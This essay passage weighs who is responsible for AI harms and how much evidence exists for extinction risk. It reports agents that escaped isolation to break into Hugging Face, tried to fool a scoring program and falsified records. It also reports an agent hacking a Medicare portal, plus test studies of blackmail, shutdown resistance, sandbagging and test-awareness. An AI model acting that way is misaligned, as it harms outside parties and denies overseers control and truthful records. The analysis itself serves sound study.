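Gebru warns about biased software and Hinton about machine takeover, which are very different dangers, but any harm raises the question of who is responsible for it. Dignum's answer is always a person or an organisation. This is easy to accept in the invented fraud case, where an official chose the threshold that produced the false accusations, but harder when a system does something its developers did not ask for or expect.

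### Four kinds of responsibility

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four in 1968, and later writers have revised his list. The four below are enough for this dispute, and one accident shows how they differ. A care home uses a machine that sets each resident's dose of a blood-thinning drug from her latest blood test. One night it sets one resident's dose at twice the correct amount, a nurse gives it, and the resident bleeds badly.

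- Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought the harm about. The machine has it and so does the nurse, just as a storm can be responsible for a power cut.
- Role responsibility is a duty that comes with a job. The nurse has to check the dose against the doctor's limits, and the manager has to get the machine serviced.
- Moral responsibility is about blame. If the manager knew that a sensor was faulty and put off the repair to save money, he deserves blame, because he understood the danger and could have acted.
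- Legal responsibility determines who must pay or go to prison. The home may owe the resident compensation even if its managers did nothing wrong, because the law usually makes employers answer for their staff's mistakes at work.

Now suppose the sensor worked, but the machine had learned from thousands of earlier patients to raise the dose for a rare combination of results, which nobody had tested. The dose was inside the doctor's limits, the nurse checked it, and the manager had followed every instruction. The machine still caused the bleeding, and the home may still have to pay, but it is hard to find anybody to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

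### Matthias's dilemma

The term "responsibility gap" comes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he relied on the traditional rule that people are responsible only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that learns from its surroundings changes its own behaviour, so its maker can no longer predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which nobody is responsible under the traditional rule.

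Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias had found only one gap out of four.

| Gap | What is missing | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anybody who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no single person could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain to each other why they acted | A doctor who can't tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software |
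| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | American states whose private contractors couldn't or wouldn't explain mistakes in welfare software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to do it | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern |

The gap Matthias described is a gap in culpability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that learning machines did not create it. In any large organisation, harm can result from many small contributions, none of them bad enough to justify blaming the person who made it. Learning systems make this worse because they are unpredictable and hard to inspect. The gap matters because people who can always escape blame have less reason to be careful. Victims are also less likely to get compensation, and an angry public may look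 for a scapegoat.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject two reactions to the problem. Fatalists such as Matthias treat it as new and insoluble. Deflationists think it is neither new nor a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, for example, pointed out in 2016 that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care. Society accepts this as long as engineers have made the risk as low as they can and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but nobody has settled what it means for a learning system.

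Other philosophers doubt that "gap" is the right word. Some think such cases have too many responsible people, which fits Dignum's long list of those who share responsibility for a parole decision or a refused mortgage. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The names suggest a useful distinction between not knowing who is responsible and giving responsibility to somebody who lacks control.

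### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design systems for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who ought to control it. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved must understand what the system can do and accept that she will have to answer for it.

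The dosing machine meets the tracking condition if, for example, it lowers the dose or asks for help before a resident has an operation, because doctors would treat the operation as a reason to do so. It meets the tracing condition if the doctor who approved the machine knew which kinds of patient its makers had tested it on and what they had left out. A nurse who approves forty doses a night without understanding them satisfies a rule that a human must approve each one, but her approval does not give anyone meaningful control.

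The 2021 paper describes the goal as systems "aligned with the relevant human reasons and capacities". The tracking condition is close to what alignment researchers want, and the tracing condition is close to what Dignum wants. So a company can't achieve meaningful human control just by deciding who is in charge, because tracking fails if nobody knows how to make the system respond to the right reasons.

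### Assigning the duties first

The responsible-AI school replies to Matthias that deployers create the gap themselves by accepting a system they cannot oversee. This moves the question of blame back to the decision to accept the system. A drunk driver may be unable to stop at a red light, but people still blame him because, before he started drinking, he could have decided not to drive. The care home likewise chose a machine whose doses nobody there could judge. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen this particular bleeding, but the manager could have foreseen that some errors would go unnoticed.

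The remedy is to assign duties before anyone switches the machine on. The home could name a doctor who can suspend it, require a second opinion for any dose increase above a set size, and decide who pays if a resident is harmed. Then the question after an accident is whether particular people did their jobs, which inquiries and courts know how to answer.

This works well for most of the cases Dignum writes about, but it has limits. A doctor who can suspend the machine but can't tell that it is going wrong will take the blame for harm she couldn't prevent. Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Duties also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

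The reply may also prove too much, because if using any system that nobody can fully inspect is careless, then nearly every company that uses a large language model is careless today. Dignum might accept this, since she prefers smaller, more specialised models. Anyone who doesn't accept it needs to say how much oversight is enough, which is the question Santoni de Sio and Mecacci put to the deflationists.

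### The break-in at Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 are the best available test of these arguments. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had tried to isolate the agents' computers from each other and from the internet, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. The agents found ways to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, and from 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

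OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The agents' apparent motive was to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Some were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them.

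Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's data. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program didn't make the check that the agents were trying to get past, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The investigators found little sign of hostility to people. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. This fits both Dignum's account of agents that pursue a goal blindly and the alignment researchers' account, which never depended on hostility.

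Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on the 19th, and the company connected the two events on the 20th. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out as the oddest detail that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some access credentials and heard that it had already done so.

### "Agents do not escape"

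In an essay of 12 September, Dignum writes "Agents do not escape" and explains that people grant an agent everything it uses. OpenAI instead describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". This wording suits OpenAI, as Air Canada's defence suited the airline. But OpenAI also writes that the incident should never have happened, and it gives a good deal of evidence against itself.

Much of this evidence supports Dignum. The first message between agents was sent on 12 May, two months before the attack. In late May a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. On 5 July the security team opened an incident, made repairs and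 let the tests resume. The people leading the response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run the software on these tests. The company now says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and controls used for its public chatbot, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

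Training was another human decision. OpenAI rewarded models for completing tasks, and some of them earned rewards by getting round the testing system. In one run, such attempts became more common as training continued. People chose the process that produced this unintended behaviour and did not check closely enough what it rewarded.

The developers didn't intend what the agents were doing. Several people noticed parts of it, but nobody put the parts together in time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci might call this a gap in active responsibility, since staff saw early signs of the danger but did not understand how serious they were. OpenAI has since written rules about who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

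Other evidence counts against Dignum's view. She writes that an agent will follow its goal blindly if nobody sets limits on how to reach it, but OpenAI had set limits. It had tried to isolate the agents, and they got out through unknown flaws. Their recorded reasoning also shows that some recognised that Hugging Face was probably outside their task and attacked it anyway. One agent stopped because it had no authority to harm outside systems, but when another posted "GO" on the message board, it treated this as permission and continued.

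Midas set no limits on his wish, but this agent had a limit, could describe it, and accepted another program's claim that the limit no longer applied. Dignum's emphasis on access rights helps less here, because no person at OpenAI had granted the access. A stricter rule would have let only people extend an agent's permissions, but it would work only if the agent followed it or something else enforced it.

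A minority of the agents refused to join, and the hundredfold improvement suggests that ordinary precautions can help a great deal. But a single agent found the access credentials, and within hours hundreds of others were using them. Even if only one agent in a hundred had still been willing to attack, that could have left seven of the 700, and one was enough to give the others access.

A columnist for the Irish site TechCentral.ie thinks the affair mostly reveals how bad information security is, and asks why nobody had disconnected the test computers completely. That is a reasonable question for OpenAI, but poor security is less persuasive as an explanation because it doesn't account for the attempt to get past it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security.

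Separating the four kinds of responsibility gives a clearer answer than calling the event an "escape". The agents caused the break-in. OpenAI's managers and security staff had the duty to prevent it, and they deserve some blame for continuing after the early warnings, though less than if they had foreseen an attack on another company. Matthias's responsibility gap would exist only if nobody could have foreseen anything like this, and OpenAI had too many warnings for that to be true. A company that left such tests unmonitored now would have even less excuse.

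METR's report can't settle how much blame OpenAI deserves. METR's agreement with the company limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and more than a thousand very long records, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, although METR says the report notes any omission important to its conclusions. The best evidence on whether OpenAI's oversight was adequate, the issue Dignum cares about most, comes from OpenAI itself.

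### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

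The damage seems to have been slight. The agent read some internal files and unpublished statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. But the case is in one way more troubling than the July attack, because nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test, so a sceptic can say they did what OpenAI had asked them to practise, only in the wrong place. The Medicare agent did, however, lack the usual safeguards of public models.

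Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
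| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that its website had the weakness |
| 23 November | The government releases the documents, after a senator asked for them |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government about the incident, including 29 days after its security team had recorded it. The email then took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI attributed its own delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in early September, about a week before the email.

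Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow a definition of public accountability from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in which a person must explain and justify his conduct to a forum that can question and judge him, and he may face consequences. In the Medicare case most of this happened, though late. OpenAI explained itself to the government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions from the Australian parliament in October. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the breach unacceptable. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company apologised and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks.

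HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news report, says that the agent broke no current law and that the government doesn't expect OpenAI to face any penalty. It also says that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so no prosecutor or court has tested the claim that the agent broke no law.

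The government also had failures to explain, since its portal was insecure and its own systems had not detected the intruder. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Australia might never have found out. Dignum can fairly say that people made every important mistake here. But under her programme, nobody can hold the company to account until somebody notices the harm, and for almost three months only OpenAI was able to notice it.

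### What the law says

Criminal law has the clearest gap. In many countries, hacking is a crime only if someone knowingly or intentionally enters a system without permission. An AI system can't be a defendant, and nobody at OpenAI intended either break-in. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, compared the situation to a gun, saying nobody should be able to argue that they "did not know the computer was loaded".

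Australia's proposed solution is close to the responsible-AI school's. In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including that officials consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious misconduct by its AI. Australia has had a similar offence for bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if somebody working for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that any director knew about the bribe. Under an equivalent law for AI, a company's guilt would depend on what it did beforehand to prevent the misconduct.

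The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that companies will have to report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and that a new regulator will be able to penalise them and test their models. The government plans to introduce the law in 2027. Until then, reporting is voluntary, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward promptly can expect some protection from penalties, much as American pilots can.

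Reporting matters for compensation too. Suppose monitoring a test costs 1 million dollars and reduces the chance of a break-in from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, and a break-in would cost outsiders 40 million. The monitoring prevents 2 million dollars of expected damage, so a company that always has to pay for the damage will buy it. But if victims trace only one break-in in four back to the company, the monitoring saves the company only half a million on average, so the company is better off financially without it.

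In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive for people who sue a company for carelessness. In some cases, courts could have presumed that the company's failure caused what the AI system did, and ordered the company to disclose evidence. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims for carelessness still depend on each country's own law.

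The revised product liability directive, by contrast, survived. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software. The resident of the care home could claim compensation from the maker of the dosing machine without proving that anybody had been careless. She would have to show that the machine was defective and that the defect harmed her, but a court could presume either point if the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

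The directive leaves part of Matthias's gap open. Unless a country decides otherwise, the maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Such a case is close to his example of a machine whose behaviour its maker couldn't foresee.

Europe's main new rule on liability for software also wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury or the loss of personal data. The attack fell outside the rule too, because OpenAI hadn't put the model that did most of the hacking on the market. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI under ordinary law.

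Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist writing in Social Europe, argues that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, so it can't cope with harm that emerges from thousands of interactions between agents. This is less of a problem in the Hugging Face case than he suggests. A court wouldn't need to know which of the 700 agents did what, because they all worked for one company. His argument is much stronger when agents from several companies act on each other's messages.

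Responsibility would be even harder to assign for an agent without an owner. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own computing and keeps running after its owner has died. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owners are abroad or hiding. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or stop its software, whether or not the agent is conscious.

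Dignum rejects legal personality for AI, and the comparison with ships shows both why the idea is attractive and why she is wary of it. Seizing a ship to compensate a victim works because the ship is valuable and its owner usually wants it back. An AI agent with an empty account would leave the victim with nothing, and a company could create such agents to shift its risks onto them. Legal personality makes most sense where an AI has no owner, which was not the situation in 2026.

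The Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. By the end of November, no court or regulator seems to have penalized OpenAI for either incident. There is usually a company to pursue under the law, but so far the main consequences for OpenAI have been delayed research, extra security and bad publicity.

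### Control over stronger systems

Dignum's premise is that whoever grants an agent access keeps control of it. This held up poorly for a few hours in June and about a week in July, then held again. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and once staff understood what was happening, they could stop the runs. The incidents therefore show that a company can lose track of its agents while still being able to switch them off.

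Alignment researchers can answer that the agents had no reason to fight for their survival and were not very good at working together. They got in each other's way and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. One of the investigators agrees on the blog Planned Obsolescence and adds that this warning "might be the last one we get".

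METR found that the agents had deliberately falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied, while experimenting with ways to fool the scoring program. The cases the investigators saw were easy to spot. But courts, auditors and journalists depend on records, so the finding should worry Dignum's side as much as the other side. If a more capable agent could falsify its records well, people might still agree that the company was responsible but be unable to find out what it was responsible for.

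None of this shows that stronger models will behave worse. OpenAI now rewards models in training for stopping when a task is impossible, and this may work. The known cases are also a poor guide to how often such things happen, because they are only the ones that companies looked for, found and disclosed. ITPro reports that OpenAI had revealed six others shortly before the Medicare case became public. Even if only one run in a hundred million ended in a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten.

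Proper investigations could reveal more. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace such incidents to their causes, including any training that rewarded the behaviour, and to judge whether the developer's remedy would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. In July, OpenAI invited the investigators and set the questions. Australia's planned regulator could test models independently. If it can also demand the records after an incident, it will be able to ask the questions about oversight that METR had to leave out.

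## Whether there is evidence that AI could cause extinction

A regulator could use a laboratory's records to establish what an agent did last month, but not whether a far more capable system would kill everybody. In her September essay, Dignum claims that the extinction percentages in the news are opinions, not estimates, and that reports of AI systems scheming or resisting shutdown come from staged tests in which the behaviour is prompted. She is mostly right about the percentages and roughly half right about the tests.

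### What a probability needs

Dignum thinks that properly estimating a probability requires a model of how the event happens, a reference class of similar past cases, and data for checking the forecasts. An insurer who sells cover against house fires has all three. If 3,000 of a million houses of the same type burned last year, the chance of a fire in such a house is about 0.3 per cent a year. Her model of how fires start lets her charge more for houses with old wiring. She calibrates her forecasts by comparing them with results. If she gave 1,000 houses a 0.3 per cent chance each and ten burned, her estimates were probably too low.

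AI has never caused an extinction, so estimates of the risk rely on comparisons with other cases, and people disagree about which cases to use. Humans have wiped out many less intelligent species, which suggests that a more intelligent machine would endanger humans. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reply in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that intelligence does not decide whether one species wipes out another. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. Comparing AI with earlier technologies that frightened people when they were new would give a much lower estimate of the risk.

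One attempt to model the risk is a 2022 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. He divided an AI catastrophe into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan and act strategically at a high level | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
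| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the steps gives about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent. The model is useful because two people who disagree can see which step they disagree about. But every input is a judgement, and small changes compound. Lowering each of the first five figures by 15 points gives 1 per cent, and raising each by 15 points gives 17 per cent.

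Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose work Dignum cites, argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that such estimates are "absolutely unscientific", Prothom Alo reports. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks a 10 per cent chance within a decade is not unreasonable, says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

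### Deciding without a measured frequency

Probability can also mean a degree of belief, which is how confident somebody is in a claim given what she knows. People can use degrees of belief to decide what to do about something that has never happened. Degrees of belief also have rules. For example, nobody can consistently think that extinction caused by AI is more likely than extinction from all causes together.

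When the Apollo 11 astronauts returned from the Moon in 1969, NASA quarantined them in case they had brought back a dangerous microbe. There were no past cases of lunar disease from which to estimate the risk, and most scientists doubted that any such disease existed. But they could not be certain, and about three weeks of isolation would do far less harm than an epidemic.

Dignum could answer that isolating three men is cheap, whereas stopping AI development would be very expensive. This is a good reply, because the cost of a precaution determines how much the exact probability matters. If a precaution removes a risk completely and costs a thousandth of the possible loss, it is worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1 per cent, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and at 50 per cent can both support it. If it costs a tenth of the loss, they will disagree. Governments can therefore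 justify audits and incident reports without agreeing on the probability, but a permanent stop is much harder to justify that way.

Dignum relies on degrees of belief too. She calls the danger of biological weapons made with AI's help "real and worth managing", although nobody has a reference class for that either. Richards and colleagues have no more data than Hinton when they call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely".

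The lack of a reference class also doesn't make a risk small, because it leaves an estimate of 0.001 per cent as unsupported as one of 10 per cent. Humanity's survival so far isn't reassuring either, since nobody would be around to record an extinction.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who runs the largest series of surveys on this question, grants that researchers' forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. But she points out that policy already rests on guesses. A government that speeds up a technology's development is guessing, usually without saying so, that its harms will be small. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than these unstated ones.

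### How far the estimates spread

Grace's team asks researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The results of the 2024 survey did not come out until September 2026.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
| Replies | 2,778 (15%) | 2,052 (10%), of which the team analysed 1,580 |
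| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Researchers' answers varied widely around the averages. The commentator Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

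In her Åbo Underrättelser column *Kommer AI att döda oss alla?*, which cites Dignum on the missing data, Linda Mannila also criticises the claim, made three years ago, that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more. She says it rested on the answers of 81 people. The newer survey gives the claim stronger support. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But nine out of ten invited researchers did not reply.

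People who worry about extinction may have been more likely to answer the surveys. Grace thinks this had little effect in 2023, because the invitation did not mention risk. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as other respondents. Their estimate counts against Dignum's remark that such figures usually come from people with a professional or commercial stake in the answer. The remark fits the headlines of September 2026 better than the surveys, which probably underrepresent people from the leading companies.

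Estimates of extinction risk seem to depend more on how researchers ask the question than on who answers it. Grace cites an experiment in which people first saw the probabilities of rare events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. She replies that nobody has reported replicating the effect, and that a person who means 0.0001 per cent would write 0 or 1, not 5. This is a fair defence of the median, but an estimate that changed a millionfold with the wording of the question would be too unreliable for an insurer to use.

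Expert panels disagree about smaller disasters as well. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. They estimated that if AI development continued as usual, 18 of 24 types of risk each had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, by 2030. If 18 independent risks each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely.

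The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, put a similar question to a different panel. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. The experts saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a chance of about 16 per cent by that year. The risks in the other study overlap, so 85 per cent is too high, but overlap can hardly explain the whole difference.

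Agreement on a number also proves little. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey question. The models learned from text that people wrote, including text about these surveys, so their figure adds no independent evidence.

### How forecasters have done

If nobody can check forecasts of extinction, it might help to check how accurate the forecasters are on other questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 169 people. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate or disease, and the others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. They argued for months and could win money. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the organisers hoped the participants' forecasts would converge, but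 they mostly didn't.

In the results, published in 2023, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 per cent of participants' estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given the actual results on four milestones an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. One of the milestones was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent.

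Experts were still underestimating AI in late 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of a set of hard programming problems the best model would solve. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. That is five correct solutions, as the set had only 15 problems, but the institute concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

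The specialists were less wrong about AI, but the tournament results are not evidence that they are also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because both had been too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, and they did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the present trend would continue.

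Benchmarks measure what AI can do, which is only part of the question. In Carlsmith's model, fast progress most directly affects the first step. Raising the probability of that step from 65 to 100 per cent raises the overall risk estimate from 5 to about 8 per cent. The remaining steps depend on how AI systems behave and how people respond.

But the forecasters' estimates do depend on how fast AI progresses. In the 2026 survey the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, the overall risk would be about 3.6 per cent if rapid progress had a one-in-five chance, and 6 per cent if the two were equally likely. So an expert who accepts those two figures and learns that he has underestimated progress should worry more. However,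 rapid progress here means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and solving five programming problems is a long way from that.

### Tests of blackmail, shutdown and concealment

Dignum's other claim is about laboratory behaviour. By "the behaviour is prompted", she could mean that researchers tell a model to deceive somebody, or that they put it in a situation where deception would help it reach a goal and then watch what it does. Three well-known studies from 2025 did the latter.

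Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave each of 16 models control of a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair.

Palisade Research, a non-profit in California, had models solve simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on.

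OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, looked for covert actions in more than 180 simulated situations. In one, a model would not be released if it did well on a test, so it had a reason to give wrong answers on purpose.

| Test and model | First result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, Claude Opus 4 | 96% of runs | 37% after an instruction not to use personal information as leverage |
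| Blocking shutdown, OpenAI's o3 | 79% of runs | 7% after an instruction to allow shutdown |
| Covert actions, OpenAI's o3 | 13% of runs | 0.4% after training against them |

Nobody told these models to blackmail, sabotage or lie, but Dignum is right that the researchers designed the situations to bring out such behaviour. Lynch's team closed off most of the harmless ways for the model to reach its goal. When the story contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, the models almost never blackmailed anyone. The 96 per cent rate therefore does not show how often an AI assistant would blackmail someone in a real office, and the team knew of no real cases.

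The shutdown test gives Dignum more support. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind repeated it, clearly stating that shutdown took priority over the maths, and o3 then complied every time. They thought the model had been unsure which instruction mattered more, rather than trying to preserve itself. Their explanation is very close to Dignum's account of an agent that pursues its goal because nobody gave it a limit.

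Palisade's longer study, which ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that an explicit instruction not to interfere with shutdown was enough for some models but not others. The most resistant model interfered in up to 97 per cent of runs despite the instruction.

A test can be informative even if it is staged. Engineers crash cars on purpose, and what they learn about seat belts still applies on the road. But just as crash tests don't measure how often drivers crash, these studies don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

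The test results may even understate the problem, because models can often tell when they are being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55 per cent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that the blackmail scenario was real, and in 6.5 per cent when it wrote that the scenario was a test. Apollo and OpenAI also found that models misbehaved less when they recognised a test, so part of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent may have come from models recognising tests more often.

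Dignum adds that researchers see "a pattern in text, not a decision". But in the shutdown test the text was a command that disabled a program, and the command would have had the same effect whether or not it reflected a decision. Her description also fits the July break-in at Hugging Face poorly. The agents were taking part in an artificial hacking test, but no researcher had arranged for them to attack another company.

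These studies are evidence that current training doesn't reliably produce models that respect limits. They are relevant to the third and fourth steps of Carlsmith's argument but provide very little evidence about the fifth, in which humanity permanently loses power.

### Whether anything could kill everybody

In the blog post *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) breaks risk down into the probability of a hazard, the value of what it threatens, and how vulnerable the threatened thing is. In most extinction scenarios the direct hazard is a virus or a nuclear weapon, and AI only makes it more likely. He concludes that the relevant evidence belongs to other sciences, and that people who take the danger seriously should also want better public health and nuclear disarmament. If he is right, AI researchers who estimate the probability of extinction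 are partly guessing about epidemiology.

The evidence from those sciences is moderately reassuring. In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh explains that a virus that kills quickly tends to spread less, because its victims die before they infect many others. The Black Death killed more than a third of Europeans, and medicine is now far better. He thinks the world's nuclear weapons could perhaps kill half of humanity, mostly through famine. In a 2025 study, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that extinction would be extremely hard to cause by any of these means, but they could not rule it out.

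These findings don't apply to a permanent loss of human power, which is also an existential risk and could happen without killing anyone. Benthall asks which outcomes count as "similarly bad" to extinction, and the surveys don't define the phrase. Grace herself suspects that many respondents had something other than extinction in mind.

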